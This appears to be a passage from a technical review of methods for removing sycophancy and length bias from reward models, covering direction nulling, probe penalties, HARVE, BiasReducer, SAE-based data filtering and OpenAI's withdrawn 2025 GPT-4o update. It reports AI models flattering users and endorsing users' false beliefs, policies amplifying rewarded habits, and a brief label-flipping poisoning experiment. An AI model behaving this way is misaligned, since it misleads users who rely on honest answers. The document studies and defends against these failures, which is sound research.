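A reward model can score answers well while ignoring padding, but not while ignoring agreement, because agreeing with the user is right whenever the user is right. An edit therefore has to distinguish agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the right one leads by q points when the user expresses no opinion. Suppose also that the reward model adds a bonus s to whichever answer the user suggests. The right answer then leads by

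q + s if the user is right, and q − s if the user is wrong.

With s = 2, a reward model with q = 1 prefers the right answer on its own but switches to the wrong one if the user suggests it. With q = −1, it prefers the wrong answer on its own but switches to the right one if the user suggests it. Removing the bonus stops users' mistakes from changing the reward model's preference, but it also stops their corrections from doing so.

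The ideal bonus for matching the user's suggested answer isn't necessarily zero. If q is the log-odds that an answer is right, and users who suggest answers are right 80 percent of the time, independently of the model's own mistakes, the correct bonus is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

### Nulling an agreement direction

Regressive agreement means accepting a user's wrong suggestion, and progressive agreement means accepting a correct one. Fein and colleagues measured both by adding "I think the answer is ..." to the questions they had used to study hedging.

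On questions where it ranked the correct answer first without a user's suggestion, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the user's wrong answer 58.3 percent of the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the lowest rate, at 23.7 percent. When the user suggested the correct answer to such questions, the two models preferred it 99.6 and 95.9 percent of the time, respectively. The older DeBERTa model did so only 60.2 percent of the time, so even a correct suggestion often moved the correct answer out of first place.

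Fein and colleagues found an agreement direction by comparing the hidden states of responses that repeated the user's suggestion with those of responses that gave another answer. They then nulled this direction at full strength. The table shows averages over the four question sets, equally weighted. It reports caving on questions the reward model gets right without the user's suggestion, and helpful agreement on questions it gets wrong without it.

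| Reward model | Caving to a wrong user (%) | Helpful agreement with a correct user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

Caving fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the drop was significant in 12. But helpful agreement fell in 18, usually by much more. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, caving fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent and helpful agreement from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. After the edit, the model accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, though the two rates come from different questions.

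The drop in helpful agreement only partly reflects a loss of judgment, because the user is always right in that part of the test and a reward model that agreed with everything would score 100 percent. The trade-off is still poor, since caving fell by about 6 points and helpful agreement by 24, averaged over all 20 combinations.

A smaller bonus for agreement explains most of this pattern, but not AllenAI-Llama-8B's results on GSM8K. There, helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent, while caving rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. The edit probably also removed some information about which answer was right. Half-strength removal might have done less damage, as it did for stated confidence, but Fein and colleagues didn't vary the strength here.

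### What a failed linear probe proves

Fein and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to test whether a linear classifier could distinguish regressive from progressive agreement in the last hidden state. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

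| Classification | AUC before removing a direction | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise answer | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Regressive or progressive agreement | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

They take this as independent evidence that sycophancy is a high-complexity bias, but the two rows are not equivalent tests. The length classifier only has to recognize a long answer, while the agreement classifier has to recognize whether the agreement is deserved. A length test comparable to the agreement test would separate useful detail from padding, which might also be hard. Separating agreeing responses from disagreeing ones would be comparable to the existing length test, and might be easy.

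The low AUCs do show an obstacle to editing the reward head. Because the head is linear, no change to its weight vector w can make it consistently reward deserved agreement and penalize undeserved agreement unless some direction distinguishes the two.

But a failed linear probe doesn't prove the network lacks the information. A nonlinear classifier might find it, or a linear one might find it in an earlier layer or with more examples. The test also pools different prompts, which can mislead here as it can with length. If deserved agreement always scored 1 point above undeserved agreement on the same question, but the average score varied by 20 points between questions, a classifier applied to all the questions together would do little better than guessing.

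The severity of the failure also varies across models. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest AUC (0.77) and was the least sycophantic, while DeBERTa had the lowest (0.49) and was the most sycophantic. The other three models followed nearly the same order. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the separation may depend on how well a reward model encodes the correct answers. If so, more capable reward models might be easier to edit.

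### Subtracting a probe's output from the reward

An early experiment reached a more optimistic result with reward models built on Llama 2. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to produce a sycophancy score S from a reward model's activations, then replaced the reward R with

R − λS.

This penalty leaves the network unchanged and corrects its final score, but it needs access to the activations. The probe read layer 16, so the penalty isn't equivalent to editing the reward head. If the probe had read the last hidden state through a unit vector p, the penalty would be the same as changing the head from w to w − λp, where λ is chosen. Nulling would change the head to w − (w·p)p, which removes only its existing reliance on p, while the penalty subtracts λp even if the original reward doesn't depend on p.

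The probe's 398 examples came from four sources:

- survey questions on which the user stated an opinion
- movie reviews that the user had classified as positive or negative
- open-ended questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy
- requests for feedback on a poem that the user liked or disliked

A probe trained only on the survey questions learned to penalize all agreement. Papadatos and Freedman included the movie reviews to correct this. The reviews have right answers, so agreement could be labeled sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The resulting probe classified 94 percent of test examples correctly. But the reviews made up only a quarter of the data, and agreement on the surveys and poems always counted as sycophantic, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how well the probe distinguished deserved from undeserved agreement.

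To test the new reward, they sampled up to 32 comments on each poem from the language model OpenChat-3.5 and selected the highest-scoring one. They did this with no opinion from the user, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether the comment after each opinion was more positive than the comment without one. The positivity gap is the percentage of comments that were more positive after "like" minus the percentage that were more positive after "dislike". For Starling-LM, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the gap was 70 − 7 = 63 points.

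On 300 poems, selecting with the original reward model, UltraRM, widened the gap as the number of samples grew, while subtracting the probe's score narrowed it. A second reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap without the probe and narrowed it further with it. Optimizing a reward model trained on preferences therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided some human bias because it was trained entirely on synthetic preferences. They also consider that it may have been too weak to learn sycophancy.

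The penalty made the selected comments depend less on the user's opinion. But a poem has no correct rating, so the test couldn't detect a loss of helpful agreement, which was the main drawback in the experiment by Fein and colleagues. The probe's poem data used neutral comments as the non-sycophantic examples, so the penalty might also favor bland comments. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with performance to future research. They also didn't train a policy, but Liu and colleagues later measured sycophancy in policies trained by GRPO with BiasReducer.

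### Training with a planted phrase

Training can in principle teach a reward model directly to distinguish correctness from agreement with the user. A dataset could include each question twice, once from a user who states the right answer and once from a user who states a wrong one, and mark the correct response as preferred both times. The preferred response would then agree with the user in only half the comparisons, so only correctness would predict the label.

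In a simpler test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and trained a reward model with DIR, their debiasing loss. In the most heavily contaminated version, the phrase appeared in 80 percent of the examples, and in 70 percent of those it was on the preferred response.

With ordinary training on this version, accuracy was 86.4 percent on unmodified pairs but 79.7 percent when the worse response began with the phrase. DIR reached 87.2 and 86.2 percent, reducing the gap from 6.7 points to 1.0. With 20 percent contamination, however, the rival method InfoRM, which compresses the hidden states without targeting a specific bias, was more accurate than DIR on pairs with the phrase (86.6 versus 85.1 percent).

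Correcting a second bias at the same time reduced DIR's benefit on sycophancy. With 40 percent contamination, DIR raised accuracy on pairs with the phrase from 82.6 to 88.6 percent when it targeted sycophancy alone, but only to 84.4 percent when it also targeted length. But the combined version had the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 69.96 percent compared with 67.25 percent for ordinary training.

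This is good evidence that training can stop a reward model from relying on a flattering phrase, but weak evidence about sycophancy, because Li and colleagues inserted the phrase regardless of whether the user was right. The model could solve the problem by ignoring the four-word phrase, which is closer to correcting a format bias. A model that did this would miss a sycophantic response that repeated the user's mistake without using the phrase.

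Other training experiments are not much more encouraging. Training on the rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measurably reduce sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to train sycophancy out of language models with synthetic examples. It reduced sycophancy by an average of 20 percent on the type of survey used for training, but the improvement didn't carry over to questions about politics or philosophy.

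### A penalty only when the user is wrong

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps optimization from increasing sycophancy. They consider only prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with it and those that don't.

Let β be the strength of the KL penalty, as before. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its other responses. Under the exponential formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. If the starting policy agrees 30 percent of the time and m₁/m₀ = 2, the trained policy agrees 46 percent of the time.

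The correction subtracts

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing response, or nothing if m₁ is no larger than m₀. This multiplies the odds of agreement by m₀/m₁, which cancels the increase and returns the rate to 30 percent. All agreeing responses lose the same amount, so training can still favor the better ones among them. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting the constraint is as close, in KL divergence, to the one that uncorrected training would produce.

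The required penalty depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Suppose that all corrections score 1, while 90 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and 10 percent score 3. Corrections score higher on average, and training at β = 2 reduces agreement. At β = 1, training gives the few agreeing responses that score 3 enough weight to increase agreement overall. An audit that compares only mean scores would miss that increase.

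The paper also traces the bias to the preference data. If the Bradley–Terry model fits annotators' choices, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the annotators' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing one, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response with 60 percent probability in nine of ten pairs, and the correcting response with 99 percent probability in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the correcting responses have the higher mean reward even though annotators choose agreement more often. Someone repairing the dataset therefore can't judge the bias by counting how often annotators choose agreement.

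For each of a set of factual questions containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so a penalty on every prompt would often be unnecessary.

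Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, which requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. With both, the penalty never applies to deserved agreement. But knowing when the user is wrong is the main difficulty for the edits, and the theorem assumes this problem is solved. It also guarantees only that the policy will not become more sycophantic than it was at the start, when it may already have been quite sycophantic.

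### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

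Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data will favor agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Users who give thumbs-up ratings are rating responses to their own prompts. But OpenAI's use of these ratings is a single case and doesn't test the conjecture, especially since OpenAI changed several things at once.

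Standard tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A reward model audit might not have caught the problem either, if each reward was acceptable and the fault was in how the rewards were weighted. Neither nulling a direction nor relabeling one model's preference pairs would have corrected that weighting.

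OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same update, lists refining training techniques and system prompts among the planned remedies.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The evidence looks contradictory partly because these sources use "sycophancy" for different things:

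| Source | What counts as sycophancy | Role of users who are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Scoring the user's wrong answer above the correct one | Tested separately |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Feedback on a poem that follows the user's opinion of it | None, since the poems have no correct rating |
| Li and colleagues | Opening with "Yes, you are right." | Not distinguished from users who are wrong |
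| Shapira and colleagues | Endorsing a user's false belief | Excluded by definition |
| OpenAI | Flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions | Often no factual answer to be right about |

Different definitions of sycophancy probably explain most of the disagreement between the two internal methods. Nulling also reduced caving in most cases, and it looks worse than the probe penalty mainly because Fein and colleagues checked what happened when users were right. The difference in definitions also means that the poem results give only limited support to the correction for false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues cite them as empirical validation, but liking a poem isn't a false belief, and Papadatos and Freedman applied their penalty to every prompt.

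Some of the difference may come from the methods. Papadatos and Freedman used a middle layer, averaged activations over the whole response for open-ended questions, and included some labels that depended on whether the user was right. Fein and colleagues used only the last token's final state and a direction for agreement in general. Training probes at several layers of a current reward model, with equal numbers of deserved and undeserved agreements, would show which of these choices matters. The test would need to measure both caving and helpful agreement, because an edit can improve either one just by changing how often the model agrees.

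## Direct comparisons of editing with retraining

Two papers from 2026, on the methods HARVE and BiasReducer, compare editing with retraining on the same reward models and test pairs, which avoids mismatched definitions. Both methods change only the reward head's weight vector w, and both papers report that editing beats fine-tuning on average. The papers share three authors, so they aren't independent evidence.

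### HARVE: removing several directions at once

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight public reward models on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs they assembled. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test or a justified "likely" taken out. The flawed answers are almost exactly as long as the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following.

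For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst. It takes the training pairs in which the model scores the flawed answer higher, averages the differences h(flawed) − h(good) for each kind, and rescales each average to a unit vector. These vectors overlap, so HARVE finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. The new head is

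w' = w − αUUᵀw.

When there is only one direction, this is the same nulling that Fein and colleagues used. Each direction is based on few examples, about nine pairs on average and sometimes only three.

The competing method fine-tunes the reward model with LoRA on all 157 training pairs, mixed with 471 or 785 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight models, with the larger mixture used for fine-tuning.

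| Test pairs | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | HARVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62.3 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Other flaws | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 56.4 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

HARVE did much better than fine-tuning on the flaws it targets. Its average gain in the per-model results is 24.0 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. On the other flaws, fine-tuning did better for five of the eight models. HARVE lowered accuracy on those flaws for three models, although the paper reports that it improved all eight.

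The RM-Bench result is weaker than it looks. Almost half of the average gain comes from one model, RM-Mistral, which rose from 44.4 to 65.1 percent. Liu and colleagues also looked at RM-Bench when choosing the strength α for each model, so it isn't an independent test of the edit.

The chosen strengths (α) range from 1.10 to 2.50, all above 1, so every edited model penalizes what it used to reward along the targeted directions. For RM-Mistral, at α = 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as large as the original reward. In RewardHackBench, the flawed answer is always supposed to lose, so the benchmark can't show whether the edited models also penalize genuine citations, for example.

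Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part shared with general style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 percentage points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the parts interact, but accuracy can follow this pattern even when the parts' effects on the score are additive. For example, if a flawed answer scores 2 points higher than the better answer and each part contributes 1.2 points to its lead, removing either part leaves the flawed answer ahead, while removing both puts it behind.

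### How BiasReducer builds its edits

BiasReducer builds an edit for each of seven attributes chosen in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then selects the edits needed for a new dataset. It would probably still miss an unforeseen habit such as "galactic".

To measure the attributes, Liu and colleagues took 53,678 preference pairs and computed the difference u = h(chosen) − h(rejected) for each. They trained a small sparse autoencoder to encode u as a vector z and reconstruct u from z. Ordinary training doesn't determine what each coordinate of z represents, so they reserved one coordinate for each attribute and placed two requirements on it. The length coordinate, for example, must track the difference in word count more closely than any other coordinate does, and it must change in the correct direction when a controlled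 rewrite lengthens or shortens a response. An extra coordinate absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that the rewriter's habits aren't counted as length.

On held-out pairs, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinate from an ordinary SAE. Even at 0.55, z is a fairly rough measure.

To find the direction of an edit, BiasReducer applies the encoder to individual responses and computes

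C = Cov(h, z),

where z is now the single coordinate for the attribute. Each entry of C is the covariance between z and one entry of the hidden state. If z took only the values 0 and 1, C would point along the difference between the two groups' means, as in the experiments of Fein and colleagues. The edited head is

w' = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C.

At λ = 1 the reward is uncorrelated with z on the source data, because

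Cov(w'·h, z) = w'·C = w·C − (w·C / C·C)(C·C) = 0.

This removes only the linear relationship, and only for the learned coordinate. The direction C comes from ordinary responses, in which length and quality vary together, so removing it can also reduce the reward for quality, as removing the contaminated direction did in the two-axis example.

BiasReducer limits this damage by capping the loss of accuracy. For each attribute, it tries twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. Because the rule picks the largest change within that limit, it may push the correlation well past zero.

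To choose edits for a new dataset, the method needs responses and their original scores but no preference labels. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward covaries with each coordinate, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top edit. The other combines up to four edits and checks that the combination stays within the accuracy budget. With 100 unlabeled pairs from each part of a benchmark, the method chose the same top edit as it did with the full set 89 percent of the time.

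### BiasReducer against two kinds of fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two ways of further training a finished reward model. The first uses RRM's cross-prompt pairs. The second, intervention fine-tuning, uses rewritten pairs for the same seven attributes, mixed with ordinary data.

One of the three benchmarks, Arena-StyleConflict, is new. It contains 1,000 human comparisons in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial biases, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy. The table shows accuracy gains averaged across five reward models.

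| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | RRM-style fine-tuning | Intervention fine-tuning | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | +4.2 | +2.0 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | +4.8 | +4.2 | +15.7 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +6.0 | +6.9 |

The combined edit beat both kinds of fine-tuning in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. The two exceptions were on JudgeBiasBench, where GRM-8B reached 78.4 percent with RRM-style training and 74.7 percent with the edit, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 77.3 percent with RRM-style training and 75.6 percent with the edit.

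Retraining was also more competitive on mathematics. On RM-Bench-Hard, the edit's average lead over RRM-style training was 11.4 points for chat but only 1.9 for mathematics. InternLM2-7B's mathematics accuracy fell from 66.8 to 65.9 percent with the edit and rose to 67.4 with RRM-style training.

The largest gains, on Arena-StyleConflict, are the hardest to interpret. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100 percent, so overcorrection raises the score. Qwen3-1.7B's length edit gained 4.0 points at λ = 1, where the linear correlation is zero. It gained 16.4 points when BiasReducer's rule set the strength to at least 1.5, which makes the edited reward fall as the length coordinate rises. Some of that larger gain could come from a new bias toward short answers.

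BiasReducer also used information that was not available to the fine-tuned models. It selected its edits using each benchmark's unlabeled responses, and did so separately for each of the seven parts of JudgeBiasBench. The fine-tuned models stayed the same across all benchmarks.

Another experiment in the paper makes a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues picked the single edit that did best on the source data and used it on every benchmark. The average gains were 6.6 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 10.1 on Arena-StyleConflict and 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench. The fixed edit still beat both kinds of fine-tuning on the first two benchmarks, but did clearly worse than both on JudgeBiasBench. The researchers didn't test a fixed combination of several edits, which might have done better.

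### How strong the retraining baselines were

Neither paper shows that it trained its baselines well. HARVE's fine-tuning baseline makes fewer than 200 updates at a low learning rate and freezes the reward head, the only part that HARVE's edit changes. The paper tunes the edit's strength for each model but lists a single fine-tuning learning rate for all of them.

The results also suggest that training stopped short. Weighting HARVE's five flaw categories by their number of test pairs gives accuracy over the whole of RewardHackBench. In six of the eight models, fine-tuning raised this by about 3 points or less. In the other two it had a real effect, and there it nearly matched the edit:

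| Reward model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | HARVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral | 71.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| FsfairX | 71.8 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Average of all eight | 75.2 | 78.7 | 82.3 |

The paper on BiasReducer doesn't report the number of pairs, number of updates, or learning rate used for its baselines. Its RRM-style baseline is also a much smaller intervention than the original RRM, since it only continues training a finished reward model and uses a source dataset less than a tenth the size of RRM's.

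Neither paper tests the obvious baseline of fitting only the reward head, w. An engineer could store the hidden states and fit w directly to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which would take minutes. The comparison would show whether projecting out a direction works better than fitting the head to the data.

### What each method consumes

A method called "training-free" can still need new data. HARVE depends on the attorneys' answers and on rewrites that law students checked. SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues also call training-free, needed 500 constructed pairs. The table compares HARVE and BiasReducer with two fine-tuning methods. One of these, from *RewardExplainer*, uses generated explanations to choose its training pairs.

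| Method | Preference pairs | Constructed text | Training | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | 157 for directions, 79 for strength | One flawed rewrite per pair, checked by people | None | Target flaws and strength for each model |
| Fine-tuning baseline for HARVE | The same 157, plus 471 or 785 ordinary pairs | The same rewrites | LoRA, three passes | Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
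| BiasReducer | 53,678 for directions, 13,172 for strength | Rewrites for six of the seven attributes | A small autoencoder, 21,000 updates | Strength for each attribute, edits for each dataset |
| RewardExplainer's fine-tuning | 528 to 811 targeted pairs, plus as many ordinary ones | One biased rewrite per targeted pair | LoRA, three passes, after training an explainer | Biases for each model |

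BiasReducer needs a surprising amount of data for an editing method: it must run about 134,000 responses through the reward model to build and calibrate its edits. RewardExplainer's final fine-tuning of RM-Mistral uses 3,100 responses three times each. Training on a response once takes perhaps two or three times as much computation as scoring it, so the edit needs more reward-model computation than that fine-tuning run. This comparison leaves out the explainer, which takes about 3.5 hours to train on one GPU, and the thousands of rewrites used to train it.

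Computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer editing for reward models of this size, although fine-tuning needs more memory and the difference would grow with full retraining. Both approaches also need good pairs of responses, which are harder to obtain than computation because someone has to know which response is better and make sure that little else differs.

BiasReducer might work with fewer rewrites. When Liu and colleagues dropped the requirement that coordinates respond correctly to rewrites, the combined edit's average gains fell only to 6.6, 14.7 and 5.8 points on the three benchmarks. The autoencoder still used rewrites to learn the extra coordinate for artifacts, so this doesn't show that BiasReducer could work without any.

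Editing saves more work later. Once BiasReducer's seven edits are in place, adapting the reward model to a new dataset takes only some unlabeled responses and a little arithmetic. Reversing an edit only means restoring the old w. Retraining needs another run for each new bias.

### Using internals or explanations to choose the data

An engineer can also use a reward model's internals to decide which preference data to change. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this to find faulty safety labels. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an SAE on each model's activations. They had GPT-4o read examples of the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses, and kept 32 that were clearly about safety.

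SAFER then scores each pair. For the chosen response, it adds up the activations of features linked to safe behavior, subtracts those linked to unsafe behavior, and divides by the response's length. It computes the same quantity for the rejected response and subtracts it from the first. A very low score means that the rejected response is safer than the chosen one by this measure, which makes the pair a candidate for deletion.

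Deleting the lowest-scoring 4 percent and retraining raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety section from 92.3 to 94.2 percent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent for the larger. Deleting 4 percent at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 percent. Accuracy on chat didn't fall. The gains are modest and depend on the SAE. With an SAE that hadn't been fine-tuned on safety data, the same deletion lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 90.3 percent.

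Shi and colleagues also tested strict relabeling in the harmful direction, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to damage the reward model. Flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1 percent, while flipping as many at random did no harm. Repairing a model this way is harder than damaging it, because flipping a correct label always makes it wrong, while a low-scoring pair may be unusual rather than mislabeled.

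*RewardExplainer* uses written explanations instead of internal features. A language model, the explainer, reads two responses that the reward model has scored and proposes reasons for the difference, such as "restates the user's context". Another model tests each reason by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Reasons that change the score as predicted in both directions become training examples for the explainer. After this training, 48 percent of its reasons passed both tests on FsfairX, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o. The tests are still necessary because more than half of the explainer's reasons failed.

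To look for biases, the method keeps reasons that pass both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. Without a list of biases to start from, it found six in RM-Mistral, including padding, prestigious vocabulary, unrequested breadth and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then wrote each bias into rejected responses from an ordinary preference dataset, and the reward model trained on the results.

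This has the same weakness as Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, since the targeted behavior appears only in losing responses. Training against statements of uncertainty could teach the model to penalize honest ones. The ordinary preference data mixed into the training may partly offset this effect.

RewardExplainer includes a control that HARVE and BiasReducer lack: a reward model fine-tuned on the same number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives accuracy on all of RewardHackBench.

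| Reward model | Original (%) | Ordinary data (%) | Targeted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of the improvement came from training on ordinary data, without any debiasing. Any comparison of retraining with editing therefore needs a control trained on ordinary data, or it may credit a fix to the data with gains that come from more training. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data raised FsfairX's accuracy by 2.5 points and targeted data raised it by 7.8.

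These results also cast some doubt on HARVE's lead over fine-tuning. Without training on any RewardHackBench pairs, RewardExplainer's method gained 7.6 points on FsfairX and 8.5 on RM-Mistral. HARVE, which derived its directions from the benchmark's training pairs, gained 7.0 and 9.4. The two methods helped with different flaws. On FsfairX, HARVE reached 94 percent on broken legal reasoning and 62 percent on off-topic answers, while the retrained model reached 81 and 73 percent. Neither paper tries HARVE's edit on a reward model already retrained this way, though the combination could plausibly do better than either method alone.

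## Evidence from policies selected or trained with edited reward models

Better accuracy on test pairs is useful only if it leads to better responses from the policy. Fein and colleagues tested this by using edited reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. Shinoda and colleagues trained policies with DPO, and Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer with both best-of-N selection and GRPO.

These methods optimize against the reward model to different degrees. Best-of-N only selects among responses sampled from the starting policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 for N = 64 and 4.5 for N = 256. DPO changes the policy's weights, but here the reward model scored all the responses before training began, so the policy could not exploit errors in the scores of new text. GRPO scores fresh responses throughout training and can turn a rare habit into a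 constant one, as happened with the word "galactic".

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Fein and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 responses to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts. They estimated a length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt and removed it from their five reward models. The original and edited models then chose among 64 candidate responses to each of 512 other prompts. A second experiment used 512 GSM8K questions to estimate the direction and 807 for testing.

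The win rate in the table compares the edited model's choices with those of the same model before the edit, so 50 percent means no change. The correlation is between score and length among each prompt's candidates, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | Correlation with length, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
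| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 68.3 → 68.5 |

The mean absolute correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Four models chose better responses after the edit, although the three Skywork models gained less than 2 points each. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose significantly worse ones, even though its correlation also moved closer to zero. Its slight preference for shorter answers may have been sound, since the longest of 64 responses from a 1-billion-parameter model may ramble. The direction could also have captured quality as well as length, because the long and short AlpacaEval responses differ in both, whereas the earlier padding test compared only correct answers.

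Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and DeBERTa accounts for all of this gain. For each of the other four models, the net change was no more than about two questions. Before the edit, their scores had almost no correlation with length among these candidates (−0.024 to 0.030). The edit reduced these models' bias against padded answers, but ordinary samples from this policy rarely exposed that bias. DeBERTa, at 36.4 percent, is still so far behind the others that replacing it would be better than editing it.

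An average correlation near zero between reward and length also doesn't show by itself that the reward model ignores length, because a model that favored longer responses on half the prompts and shorter ones on the other half could average zero too.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Fein and colleagues compared nulling with the method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which corrects a reward model's output. The method assumes that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. It pools responses from all prompts, fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length, and subtracts that curve from the scores. The fit needs no labels and takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.1 points on average and reduced the mean absolute rank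 correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

The trouble is that some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose a reward model is indifferent to length and gives 1 point to both answers to a factual question and 3 points to both answers to an essay prompt. A straight line through the four scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting it gives:

| Prompt | Length (words) | Original score | Calibrated score |
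|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Essay | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Essay | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

The correlation over all four answers is now zero. But for each prompt the shorter answer scores 0.8 points higher, so the correction has created a length bias that the reward model didn't have. Only score differences within a prompt affect what best-of-N selects or what a policy learns.

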